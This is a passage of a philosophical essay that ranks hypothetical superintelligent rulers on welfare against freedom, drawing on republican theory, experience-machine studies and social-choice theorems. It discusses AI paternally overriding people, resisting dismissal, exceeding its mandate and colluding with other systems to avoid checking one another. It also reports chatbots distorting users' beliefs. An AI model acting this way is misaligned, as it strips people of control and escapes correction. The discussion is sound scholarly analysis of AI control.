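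The Accountable Assistant does badly when its people want to harm others. Suppose its ten people want to raid a neighbouring island, where ten others also have a welfare of 8. The raid would give the raiders 9 each and leave their victims with 0, so total welfare across both islands would fall from 160 to 90. An Assistant that obeyed its ten people would help with the raid.

The fixed limits that protected the cook from the other nine could also protect the neighbours, by making the Assistant refuse to take part whatever its people told it. The Assistant wouldn't need power over anyone to refuse, but its refusal wouldn't save the aliens, because humanity has its own weapons and only force would stop it. Luck's case therefore supports giving a superintelligence a power to interfere that people can't take away, but only to prevent mass killing. It doesn't support a ruler that interferes for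 people's own good.

### The comparison with parents

Luck's other example of acceptable domination is parenthood, where he relies on the philosopher Anca Gheaus. Gheaus is a republican who thinks that parents inevitably dominate their children. To prevent this, we would have to make it impossible for parents to use their power against a child's interests with impunity. She thinks that would sacrifice children's more important interest in adequate care, including intimacy with their parents. So she recommends bringing up children in the least dominating way available.

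Luck uses the example of children only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. He says that children are vulnerable in ways that can justify dominating them benevolently, and that adults are not. He mentions that someone could argue that humans are too immature to govern themselves, but he doesn't make that argument.

Adults would not outgrow their relation to a superintelligence the way children outgrow their dependence on their parents. Parents usually try to make themselves unnecessary, and a grown child can judge whether they used their power well. A superintelligence might teach people a great deal without bringing them any closer to being able to judge it or live without it, particularly if it kept improving.

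Permanence can't be the whole objection, though. Some adults with severe cognitive disabilities depend on a guardian all their lives, and few people think this makes guardianship wrong. But these adults need someone to decide for them, while the cook can run her own life, even if the Guardian could run it better. A court can also remove a guardian, just as teachers, doctors and neighbours can report a cruel parent. Gheaus accepts only the domination that remains after such checks have gone as far as they can without spoiling family life. There may be no outsider strong enough to check a superintelligence.

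Her reason for tolerating that remainder also doesn't apply very well to a superintelligence. Constant supervision would damage the closeness between a parent and a child, but it isn't obvious that letting people correct a superintelligence would damage anything comparable. Luck could say that such correction would take away the system's ability to stop us when we are about to do something terrible, but that repeats his argument about the aliens.

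### When people cannot understand their ruler

Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions. They limit an official's mandate, set up a body to oversee the official, or make the official easier to replace. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that these remedies assume that rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable minds. This assumption has gone unstated because it has always been true.

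Rost's test case is much closer to the Accountable Assistant than to the Guardian. He imagines a superintelligence with authority over one limited area, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system's role, and must renew its authority periodically. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. He judges the arrangement by six standards and finds that any version of it would fail four of them, including non-domination.

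Central banks illustrate the checks that Rost thinks would be missing with a superintelligence. Few legislators could set interest rates, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint a new one. If the governor explains things badly, they can still judge the results. These checks all depend on legislators being able to assess the bank's performance. With a superintelligence working in a complicated field, they might not know what had caused a result, follow the explanation or be able to enforce a sanction. The checks would then fail together, whereas normally one can make up for another.

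Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but only with warnings about its limitations. Outsiders couldn't examine how the program worked because the company treated that as a trade secret. Disclosure could solve that problem, but it wouldn't help people follow the reasoning of a superintelligence that governs well because it thinks in ways humans can't.

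This is awkward for republicans. If people are dominated because of the capability gap itself, rather than how an institution is set up, then reforming institutions "loses its target", in Rost's words. He thinks Pettit's theory lacks an account of what it would mean to contest the decisions of an agent that far outperforms us, and that providing one will take new theory.

Rost considers whether his choice of standards guarantees the result, since they come from democratic and republican thought and he applies them to something defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards. This shows that not everything fails them, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence could ever have passed. His better reply is that the failures reveal assumptions in those traditions.

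He may also overstate how much people need to understand. The cook can object to the Guardian cancelling her transfer without following its forecast, just as a patient can refuse an operation without understanding surgery. She only needs to know about the cancellation and have a right to say no. Understanding matters more when a decision affects everyone, as with a treaty, because people then have to judge whether the decision was good. It also matters when the interference is hidden. If the superintelligence talks the cook out of her restaurant by choosing which truths to tell her, she may never realise that there was anything to refuse.

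Understanding is also a problem when people give the orders. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to obey. The Assistant's people might therefore control it, in that it did what they told it, but have little idea what they were asking for.

People may also hand over control voluntarily. Rost expects legislatures to see how well the system performs and give it control of one area after another through ordinary democratic votes. In a crisis, the system may exceed its mandate, and people may approve afterwards because its actions worked. The ten people could turn the Assistant into the Guardian this way without anyone seizing power.

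Whether people *can* dismiss the Assistant depends on why it would go. It might be too weak to resist, but Rost points out that this contradicts the assumption that it is a superintelligence. Its design might make resistance impossible however clever it became, but nobody yet knows how to design such a system. Or it might value being open to correction, perhaps because its own reasoning had persuaded it that it should. Rost compares this with Cincinnatus, who resigned as dictator of Rome in 458 BC, sixteen days after his appointment, once he had dealt with the emergency. But Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to resign and could have punished him if he hadn't.

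If the Assistant leaves only because it is willing to, its people can dismiss it only while it stays willing. The same is true of the Restrained Ruler, which would also leave if its people asked. A republican who ranks the Assistant above the Ruler has to assume that something other than the Assistant's goodwill would make it leave.

Rost suggests using several superintelligences to check one another, so that people wouldn't have to be a match for any of them. This would help if one system turned against people and the others stopped it. But people would then depend on the others' willingness to intervene, and systems that could talk to each other might agree not to intervene. People would be in much the same position as Simpson's slave with three kind masters.

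## Is control over one's own life valuable apart from its results?

Republicans and Kantians often appeal to judgements about imaginary cases, such as the kindly master and his slave. Welfarists reply that these judgements are habits from a world where unchecked power usually makes lives worse. Philosophers and economists have run experiments that bear on this reply, looking at what people choose when having control, or something close to it, would leave them less happy or with less money.

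### The experience machine

The best-known trade of this kind comes from Robert Nozick. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which a machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You choose the experiences in advance and forget having chosen them once you are inside. Friendly beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everyone, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would go in for the rest of your life.

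If only the feel of a life matters, it seems that you should plug into an experience machine that simulates a more pleasant one. Most people say they wouldn't, and for decades philosophers treated this as a refutation of hedonism. But most people valuing something doesn't prove that it is good. Most people value wealth, and someone who doesn't care about it isn't making a mistake. The better argument is that the best explanation for people's refusals is that they care about living in the real world because doing so is good for them. This argument fails if something else explains the refusals better.

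Refusing the machine is also only indirect evidence about the value of control. A Guardian with such a machine could cancel the cook's transfer and give her the experience of thirty years in a crowded restaurant. She would probably object, but her reason might be that she wasn't really feeding anyone. The machine takes away real friends and achievements as well as real choices. In one respect it also gives people more control than they have now, since they choose the whole programme of experiences.

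In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the story by asking students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. He told some that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each version was given to 24 students. De Brigard concluded that people mostly want to keep the life they have, which psychologists call status quo bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that aversion to risk may also play a part.

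But in De Brigard's stories the machine is the status quo, so the bias now favours staying in. Weijers tried to remove this bias in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven stories each. In one, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. The students had to say which life would be best for Boris himself from now on. In *Nozick's experience machine* (2018), Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but leaves them in the real world. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers tested two further versions on American adults recruited online. He told one group of 140 that the machine would simulate the people they knew, and another group of 101 that their family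 and friends had all gone into machines of their own too. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland gave 81 people a version of the Boris story in which he would be equally happy either way.

| Study | Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers 2013 | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the pill | 53% |
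| De Brigard 2010 | Stay in the machine or go to prison | 87% |
| De Brigard 2010 | Stay in the machine or go to Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers 2013 | Machine or reality for Boris, who would be happier in the machine | 55% |
| Weijers 2018 | Enter the machine | 42% |
| Weijers 2018 | Enter after family and friends have entered theirs | 68% |
| Rowland | Machine or reality for Boris, equally happy in both | 10% |

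In De Brigard's prison version, only three of 24 students (13 per cent) chose reality. Writers sometimes report that figure as if it covered all his students, but half of those given the Monaco version chose reality. Those who stayed in the machine may also have had a better reason than inertia, because leaving would have meant losing everyone they knew. Weijers's later results support this, since far more people would enter the machine once their families had entered theirs.

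The shift in Weijers's earlier study, from 16 per cent to 55, also has several causes. Weijers attributes about 16 points to clearing up irrelevant features of Nozick's story, 12 to having people choose for a stranger, and 12 to making the stranger someone who had already spent half their life in the machine. Only the last change directly corrects for status quo bias, though choosing for a stranger may also reduce it. About a third of those who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that the story rules out, such as a worry that it might break down.

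Weijers's notes mention an earlier version of the Boris story, run in 2011, which said that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions. In the later version, they only felt as if they did. When the autonomy was real, 60 per cent of the answers (75 of 124) favoured the machine, compared with 55 per cent when it was an illusion, a gap that could easily be due to chance. This gives some support to the hedonist view that the illusion is as good as the real thing. But the two groups of students answered a year apart, and many of them may not have noticed a change of a few words in a long story.

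The people under the Guardian stay in the real world and keep their friends, so their situation is closer to the pill than to the machine. If about half of people would take the pill, refusals of the machine overstate how many would refuse the Guardian. But someone who takes the pill can still open a restaurant. People may also judge a whole society differently from a single life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2021 study by Inglis, who asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which machines give every sentient being constant pure pleasure. Only 5.3 per cent thought it a good future to aim for, though respondents may have been judging what is morally right rather than what is good for the individuals.

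Rowland's result looks like the strongest evidence for reality, since nine out of ten people chose it for Boris when it would make him no happier. Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, but when asked to explain their choices, only one of the 73 who picked reality said that it made no difference. The more serious problem is that Boris would be just as happy in reality, so even someone who is 99 per cent sure that only happiness matters should choose it for him, in case reality matters too.

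The same is true of the Restrained Ruler and the Accountable Assistant, which both leave people with a welfare of 8. Anyone who even slightly suspects that domination is bad has a reason to pick the Assistant. If everyone in a survey picked it, we would therefore learn very little about how much they cared about domination. To learn that, we would have to ask them to choose between the Assistant and the Guardian, where keeping control means 2 points less welfare.

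### What people will pay to decide

Economists can offer people such a trade with real money. But people often keep a decision because they expect to make it well, so the experiment has to rule out that motive. Suppose the cook can pick an investment herself, with a 50 per cent chance of winning $100, or let a manager pick it, with a better chance. She knows both chances exactly, so she can't be keeping the choice because she hopes to do better than the manager. If she cared only about the money, she would let the manager decide as soon as the manager's chance passed 50 per cent. If she waits until it reaches 60 per cent, she is willing to give up $10 of an expected $60, or about 17 per cent, to make the choice herself.

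In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed a laboratory method for separating these two motives and measuring the second. They found that a large majority of their subjects valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them. This is better evidence about control than the experience machine, because the subjects did not have to imagine leaving the real world.

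Such a measurement may not be enough to rank the agents, because how much people value control may depend on the decision. They may care much more about who decides whom they marry than about who picks an investment, and they may not mind at all who schedules their dental appointments. Moving from the Guardian to the Assistant lowers welfare by 2 points out of 10, so on that measurement alone, a cook who would give up 17 per cent of her welfare for control should stay with the Guardian, and one who would give up 25 per cent should move, whatever decisions were involved. Some of the ten people might also be glad to let the Guardian decide, even if a large majority would not.

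"Intrinsic" also has a weaker meaning here than in the philosophical dispute. For Bartling and colleagues, a decision right has intrinsic value if people want it for more than the payoff it brings. Hedonists and desire theorists can both accept that people want control in this way, since hedonists can count enjoying control as part of welfare, and desire theorists can count getting the control one wants. The experiment challenges only welfarists who think people value control purely as a means to other things.

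### Deciding for someone else

People seem to care less about control when it is someone else's. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr notes that some people who refuse the machine would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. He also found that professional philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the story.

The stranger is free to ignore advice. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) studied participants, called choice architects, who could go further and decide which options other participants would have. The options were payments at different dates, so a chooser might, for instance, take less money sooner or wait for more. The architects could have given advice instead, but they often removed the smaller, earlier payments because they believed this was good for the choosers.

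The architects removed impatient options even when all the payments were some way off. This weakens a common defence of such interference, which is that money available today tempts people into choices they don't really endorse. Someone who prefers a payment in four weeks to a larger one in eight isn't being tempted by immediate money, so her preference is harder to call a lapse.

Ambuehl and colleagues compared two explanations. Architects might take away whatever they themselves find hard to resist, as someone who can't stop eating biscuits might keep them from guests, or they might try to bring other people's choices into line with their own ideals. The second explanation fitted the data better. The architects' behaviour in the laboratory also predicted whether they supported real paternalistic policies.

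This is a milder form of Mill's suspicion that people who claim to judge someone else's good are often expressing their own tastes. The architects meant well but still went by their own idea of a good choice. That counts against letting people specify what a Guardian should aim at, because someone who admires thrift might have it cancel the cook's transfer whether or not she would be better off. It doesn't count directly against the Guardian itself, which by stipulation knows what is good for each person.

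The results also make it harder to argue from what people want to the claim that control is valuable in general. If the architects thought control was good for whoever has it, they had a reason to advise the choosers and let them decide. They may have considered that reason and found it too weak, or they may never have thought of it. The experiments suggest that most people want to make their own decisions, but give much less support to the idea that people want everyone to have the same control, which Kantians and republicans think we owe one another.

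### What people hand over to a chatbot

None of these participants was dealing with an AI. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, looks at what people do when using an AI assistant is optional. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and one of his colleagues worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

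The researchers count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. If the cook asked a chatbot about her restaurant, it might wrongly assure her that the street has plenty of customers, persuade her that security matters more than ambition, or write a resignation letter that she sends without checking that it says what she means. The researchers couldn't see what happened to people after the conversations, and usually couldn't tell what those people valued. So they mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that make such effects possible.

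One AI model filtered out conversations where the question hardly arises, such as most requests for help with code, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. On a scale with only four levels that is a lenient test, and the researchers themselves warn against treating their figures as precise. Anthropic's summary gives these rates for the severe cases:

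| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations for each type. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some type, against less than 1 per cent in software development. The researchers also found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048 per cent of all conversations, and their actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The true rates are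 probably higher, since people who regret something don't always go back and tell the chatbot.

The chatbot rarely had to pressure users, who asked it what to do, whether they were in the wrong, or what exactly to write, and usually accepted the answer. The Guardian, by contrast, overrides people who have said no. In the study, handing over a decision doesn't count as harmful in itself.

Under the study's definition, even a prisoner can count as empowered if she understands her situation and acts on her own values within it. So the cook might still count as empowered after the Guardian openly cancelled her transfer, but not if it had pressured her into values that weren't hers. The definition also gives no reason to prefer the Assistant to the Restrained Ruler. It rules out manipulation and misplaced trust, but not most of what republicans object to.

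To see how users felt about these exchanges, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had actually made judgements or taken actions that weren't true to their values. Part of that drop comes from the method, which counted expressions of regret among the signs. The share stayed above average when users had come to believe something false and sometimes acted on it.

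That last result is the clearest reason not to treat approval as proof that no harm was done. People who believe something false don't know it is false, so a ruler that misled them could still get excellent ratings. But the high ratings don't show that users were being harmed either. Someone who wanted help with a difficult message and got it has good reason to be pleased. The people who leave ratings may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer to the same question. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer.

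Companies have often trained chatbots on such ratings, using a preference model that predicts which answers people will like. Sharma's team wrote 360 test prompts with an AI's help, designed to elicit disempowering answers, and generated 32 answers to each. When they used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best answer, the share of disempowering answers didn't change much. This kind of training may therefore not make the problem worse, but it can't be relied on to remove it. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year, even within the riskiest topics. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the chatbots had changed or because the people rating them had.

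People may willingly follow an adviser without ending up better off. *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomised trials from 2025 on sustained use of AI, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. In one of them, by Luettgau and colleagues, people readily followed the AI's personal advice and were no better off for it. The Guardian's advice would by stipulation be better than that AI's, but people's willingness to follow it would not be evidence of this.

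## Can a ranking count freedom separately from welfare?

Anyone who values control apart from its results could leave the welfare figures as they are and add points for freedom. Suppose the Accountable Assistant gets a freedom score of 2, because it overrides nobody and people can dismiss it. The Restrained Ruler gets 1, because it overrides nobody but people have no hold over it. The Guardian and the Allocator get 0. An agent's overall score is then

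total welfare + *k* × freedom

where *k* is the amount of welfare that one point of freedom is worth. If *k* is 5, the Allocator scores 108, the Guardian 100, the Assistant 90 and the Ruler 85. The Assistant overtakes the Guardian once *k* passes 10 and the Allocator once it passes 14. The Ruler needs a *k* above 20 to overtake the Guardian and above 28 to overtake the Allocator.

Unlike a measure that counts autonomy as part of welfare, this formula can favour the Assistant even if nobody's life goes better under the Assistant. This appeals to republicans, but it also creates a problem.

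### The Kaplow-Shavell theorem

With *k* at 5, the Assistant ranks above the Ruler, although both give everyone 8. Suppose everyone's welfare under the Ruler rises to 8.1. The Ruler's score rises to 86, which is still below the Assistant's 90. The formula still ranks the Assistant higher even though all ten people are better off under the Ruler, which violates the Pareto principle. With a smaller *k*, the same problem remains for smaller gains in welfare. If *k* were 0.5, a rise to 8.1 would put the Ruler ahead, but a rise to 8.04 would not.

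Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, proved that adding points isn't what causes this. Let *W* be a function that gives every complete description of the world a score, and let *U*ᵢ be the welfare of person *i*. If *W* depends on anything besides welfare, there must be two states, *x* and *y*, that have different scores although everyone is equally well off in both. Otherwise we could work out every score from the welfare levels alone. Say that *x* scores higher. Let *y*⁺ be the same as *y* except that each person has slightly more of some good that makes them better off. Then:

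*U*ᵢ(*y*⁺) > *U*ᵢ(*y*) = *U*ᵢ(*x*) for every person *i*

*W*(*x*) > *W*(*y*⁺) if the extra amount is small enough

So *x* ranks above *y*⁺, although everyone is better off in *y*⁺. In our example, *x* is the Assistant's rule, *y* is the Ruler's with everyone at 8, and *y*⁺ is the Ruler's with everyone at 8.1.

The proof assumes that one function scores all the states, including *y*⁺. It also assumes that some good benefits everyone and can be added in amounts as small as we like without changing how free people are. A third assumption is continuity, which means the score can't jump when people get a tiny bit more of that good. In *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (2000), Kaplow and Shavell defend one further assumption, which they call independence. Under this assumption, whether *x* is better than *y* doesn't depend on which other states are available.

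They illustrate the theorem with the principle that wrongdoers should compensate their victims. In one legal regime, wrongdoers pay this compensation. In another, they pay higher fines instead and social insurance covers the victims, so everybody is as well off as in the first regime. If the first regime is definitely fairer, it should still rank higher when the second saves a penny per person in administrative costs, even though everyone is then a penny worse off under the first.

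Many people would gladly pay a penny for justice. Kaplow and Shavell could agree, because they count a taste for fairness as part of a person's well-being, so someone who would gladly pay the penny isn't worse off in the fairer regime. Their example therefore works only if people value the fairness at less than a penny. By the same reasoning, if the ten people don't want to live at the Ruler's mercy, Kaplow and Shavell would lower the Ruler's 8s before comparing the Ruler with the Assistant.

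The theorem also doesn't show how much people would have to sacrifice. With *k* at 5, the formula ranks the Assistant higher until the Ruler gives everyone 8.5, so each person could lose at most half a point. Someone might consider that a fair exchange for not having a master.

If *k* is above 10, however, the formula ranks the Assistant above the Guardian, and everyone loses 2 points. We can see this without the theorem, because, as Kaplow and Shavell point out, when people are all in the same position, any choice other than the one best for their welfare makes all of them worse off. They think such cases matter especially to Kantians, because the categorical imperative requires people to set aside their own advantages and judge a principle as if everyone were similarly placed. But a Kantian can judge impartially and still reject the Guardian, because she may be willing for everyone, herself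 included, to lose 2 points in order to keep control of their own lives.

In a comment on the theorem, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accept it for a society in which everyone's utility function is fixed. But social choice theorists usually take welfarism to also require the same rule for combining utilities whatever people's utility functions are, and proving that takes stronger assumptions. The theorem doesn't rule out a case in which the people of one island rank rulers by total welfare, while the people of another, who remember slavery, rank them by the welfare of the worst off. Both groups consider only welfare when they compare two rulers, but their history determines which rule they use.

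In their reply, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree but call the point irrelevant to their purpose, because the principles they are criticising all tell a single society to consider something besides welfare. Republican principles seem to do this too. The island that remembers slavery could put the Allocator last, but it would still have to rank the Ruler and the Assistant equally when both give everyone 8.

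### Sen's two readers

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, found a conflict between the Pareto principle and rights over personal choices. His result concerns people's preferences, not how well their lives go. Under the Pareto principle, as Chang (2000) states it in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, if each individual prefers one state of affairs to another, social welfare must be higher in the first.

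Sen's example involves a single copy of D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which was notorious at the time for its sex scenes. A prude and a lewd man could each read it, or nobody could. The prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because the prude's reaction would amuse him even more than the book. He would also rather read it himself than see it go unread. Their preferences, from best to worst, are:

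| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

We can now compare the three outcomes two at a time:

1. Either the prude reads the book or nobody does. Only the prude's own reading is at stake, and he doesn't want to read it. So it is better that nobody reads it than that the prude does.
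2. Either the lewd man reads it or nobody does. Only his own reading is at stake, and he wants to. So it is better that he reads it than that nobody does.
3. Either the prude reads it or the lewd man does. Both men prefer that the prude reads it. So, by the Pareto principle, that is better.

The first two steps rank the lewd man reading the book above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above the prude reading it. But the third step ranks the prude reading it above the lewd man reading it. So each outcome is worse than one of the others.

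Sen proved, without assuming continuity, that no rule for social choice can accept every possible set of preferences, respect the Pareto principle, and give at least two people the final say over one personal choice each. The result is therefore a problem even for someone who would protect very few choices.

The cook wants to open the restaurant and nobody else minds, so her right to decide and the Pareto principle agree if we judge by preferences. They conflict only if we judge by what would make her life more pleasant instead of what she wants. In the book case, by contrast, the conflict comes from the two men's preferences about each other. A ruler who wanted to satisfy everyone's preferences could make the prude read the book, and both men would prefer that outcome to the one that results if each decides for himself.

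To ignore the preferences that cause the trouble, we would need some way to decide which ones to leave out. We might leave out the prude's preference because what the lewd man reads is none of the prude's business, and Carlsmith would call it a meddling preference. But Kaplow and Shavell point out that if we ignored every preference about other people, we would also ignore love for one's children and concern for people in distress. People will disagree about which preferences to leave out for much the same reasons that they disagree about the book.

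This solution may be especially difficult for republicans. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that Pettit's account of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's and leads to a version of the same paradox, and that republicans can't easily avoid the paradox by restricting the preferences people may have. Republicans want people to be protected whatever others come to want, so they can hardly assume that nobody will want to meddle.

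Some theorists hoped the paradox might be less severe if the two men could describe the same event differently, with the prude seeing corruption where the lewd man sees entertainment. According to Mapping Ignorance, a science blog, the philosopher Hun Chung has since proved that the conflict can still arise in that case.

### Other ways to combine freedom and welfare

Instead of adding freedom to welfare, a ranking could order agents by one and use the other only to break ties. It could also use a threshold, placing agents that leave certain protected choices to people above agents that don't, and ordering each group by welfare. The table uses total welfare and the same freedom scores as before. Its narrow threshold protects only the choice of whether others may use one's body or labour, while the wide one also protects the choice of how to earn a living.

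| Ranking | Order of the four agents | Can it favour an agent that leaves everyone worse off? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, *k* = 5 | Allocator, Guardian, Assistant, Ruler | Yes, but not among these four |
| Weighted sum, *k* = 15 | Assistant, Allocator, Guardian, Ruler | Yes |
| Welfare first, freedom to break ties | Allocator, Guardian, Assistant, Ruler | No |
| Freedom first, welfare to break ties | Assistant, Ruler, Allocator, Guardian | Yes |
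| Narrow threshold | Guardian, then Assistant and Ruler equal, then Allocator | Yes, but not among these four |
| Wide threshold | Assistant and Ruler equal, then Allocator, then Guardian | Yes |

The Allocator ranks as high as it does only because the table uses total welfare and not the welfare of the worst off.

Using **freedom as a tie-breaker** between equal levels of welfare gives the only ranking in the table that never violates the Pareto principle. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, uses a tie-breaker to show that the theorem needs continuity. The Assistant ranks above the Ruler when both give everyone a welfare of 8, but the Ruler ranks higher if its people have even a millionth of a point more.

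Kaplow and Shavell say they wouldn't take seriously a notion of fairness that mattered only when everything else was exactly equal. They add that continuity is a very weak requirement. Even if a great deal of freedom could outweigh only a trillionth as much welfare, the ranking would be continuous and their proof would apply. For the proof not to apply, freedom would have to count for less than any amount of welfare, however small.

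Nobody can measure welfare to a millionth of a point either. Woo (2018), in *Kaplow–Shavell welfarism without continuity*, considers the theorem's continuity assumption problematic and replaces it with one he calls proximity preservation, which is meant to keep small errors from growing into large ones. The risk of such errors is a good reason to distrust the tie-breaker. If we slightly overestimated how well people lived under the Ruler, we would recommend it over the Assistant, and the ten people would lose their power to dismiss their ruler.

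We might treat small differences in welfare as ties, but then the ranking can go in a circle, as it did with the prude and the lewd man. Suppose any difference under 0.15 points per person counts as a tie, and people have a welfare of 8 under the Assistant, 8.1 under the Ruler and 8.2 under the Guardian. The Assistant ranks above the Ruler, because they are tied on welfare and the Assistant leaves people freer. The Ruler ranks above the Guardian for the same reason. But the Guardian ranks above the Assistant, because a difference of 0.2 is too large to be a tie.

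Republicans who think a tie-breaker gives freedom too little weight could rank by freedom first and use welfare only to break ties. This gives them the order they want for the Assistant, the Ruler and the Guardian, but it doesn't escape the theorem. Kaplow and Shavell note that a discontinuous ranking escapes only if welfare takes priority over fairness. With freedom first, the Assistant would rank above the Guardian even if its people had a welfare of 1 each and the Guardian's had 1,000.

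John Rawls gave the basic liberties priority over income and wealth, but only once a society is well enough off for people to exercise those liberties effectively. We could similarly put freedom first only among agents that give everyone at least, say, 5 points of welfare. The Assistant, whose people have 8 each, would still beat the Guardian, whose people have 10, but an Assistant whose people had only 1 would lose. This rule is much more believable, but it still means that no increase in welfare above 5 could make up for the slightest loss of freedom. We would also have to measure freedom as exactly as the tie-breaker requires us to measure welfare.

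A threshold, like most constitutions, protects particular choices, such as what to believe or whom to marry, without trying to maximise freedom in general. How it ranks the Guardian depends entirely on which choices it protects. The narrow threshold puts first the Guardian, which never uses anyone's body or labour for others, but the wide one puts the Guardian last, because the cook isn't allowed to run a restaurant. Neither threshold distinguishes the Ruler from the Assistant, since both agents leave people all the protected choices. A republican would have to protect the power to dismiss one's ruler as well, and then only the Assistant would pass.

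The threshold can break the Pareto principle wherever we draw it. Imagine an agent that, without asking, makes each of the ten people work for the others one day a year and leaves everyone with a welfare of 11. Under the narrow threshold, it ranks below the Guardian, which gives everyone 10. It would rank the same if it took a hundred days and produced the same welfare. A sharp line is an odd way to measure how good a ruler is, though it is useful to judges, who need to know when a right applies.

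### Rights outside the ranking

We could keep the ranking purely welfarist and, as Kantians can, treat people's rights as a limit on who may put the Guardian in charge. This formally satisfies the Pareto principle, but if the ten people refuse the Guardian, they still end up with 8 instead of 10. Kaplow and Shavell are interested in which policies to adopt, so they would presumably say that respecting freedom still makes everyone worse off.

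Chang thinks rights needn't have this effect if people can waive them. He proposes that everyone has a right to the fairest arrangement, but that if everyone prefers another arrangement, they waive that right and the one they prefer ranks higher.

The drawback is that the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. In Sen's example, the prude has a right not to read the book, so nobody reading it ranks above him reading it. But if the lewd man could read it, and would otherwise be entitled to, the prude may agree to read it himself to prevent that. If he agrees, him reading it ranks above nobody reading it. If the lewd man couldn't read the book, perhaps because he didn't know the language, nobody reading it would again rank higher.

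Kaplow and Shavell call this dependence absurd, and give an example with three regimes. In the first, Bill, a rich and unpleasant man, does very well and everyone else is close to starvation, but nobody violates anyone's rights. In the second, a trivial violation of one of Bill's rights leaves him a cent worse off and everyone else far better off. In the third, nobody violates any rights, Bill is much worse off than in the first, and everyone else is better off than in the first but worse off than in the second. As they apply Chang's approach, we should choose the first regime over the second because of Bill's right. But if the third is also available, we should choose the second.

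Chang replies that the example is disturbing only because it assumes an unreasonable theory of fairness, which lets Bill veto relief for starving people. He is right that a better theory wouldn't give Bill that veto, but such a theory could still make the ranking of two regimes depend on a third. Chang accepts this and thinks it follows from taking seriously people's power to waive their rights. He has a point, since what people will agree to in ordinary life often depends on what would happen if they refused.

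It is also a reason for caution about a superintelligence. An agent that controlled people's options could get them to waive their rights by removing the alternatives they would have preferred to its offer.

Whether the Guardian can rely on a waiver depends on what counts as one. If we infer that people waive their rights whenever doing so would make them better off, all ten waive them and the Guardian ranks first. But the cook has refused, even though she accepts the forecast. If a waiver has to come from her, she keeps her right to decide, even though welfare figures are higher under the Guardian.

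### Giving up the Pareto principle

Most people who rank the Assistant above the Guardian will probably have to deny that what is better for everyone's welfare is always better. How much of that principle they give up depends on what the ten people want.

In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, Sen distinguished a person's well-being from her agency, which is her pursuit of whatever goals and values she has reason to care about. Pursuing them needn't make her own life better. A woman who spends her savings on a campaign to free political prisoners may be worse off and still have done what she most wanted to do. Similarly, the cook may think she would be better off under the Guardian and still want to decide for herself.

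If all ten people feel as she does, the Guardian is better for everyone's well-being, but everyone prefers the Assistant. We could rank the agents separately on well-being and agency. The Guardian would then rank higher on well-being and the Assistant on agency, with no overall order. This seems to describe the choice accurately, but it is little help to someone who has to make it. Someone who goes by agency breaks the Pareto principle for welfare but keeps it for preferences, and can justify the decision to the ten people on the grounds that they all prefer the Assistant.

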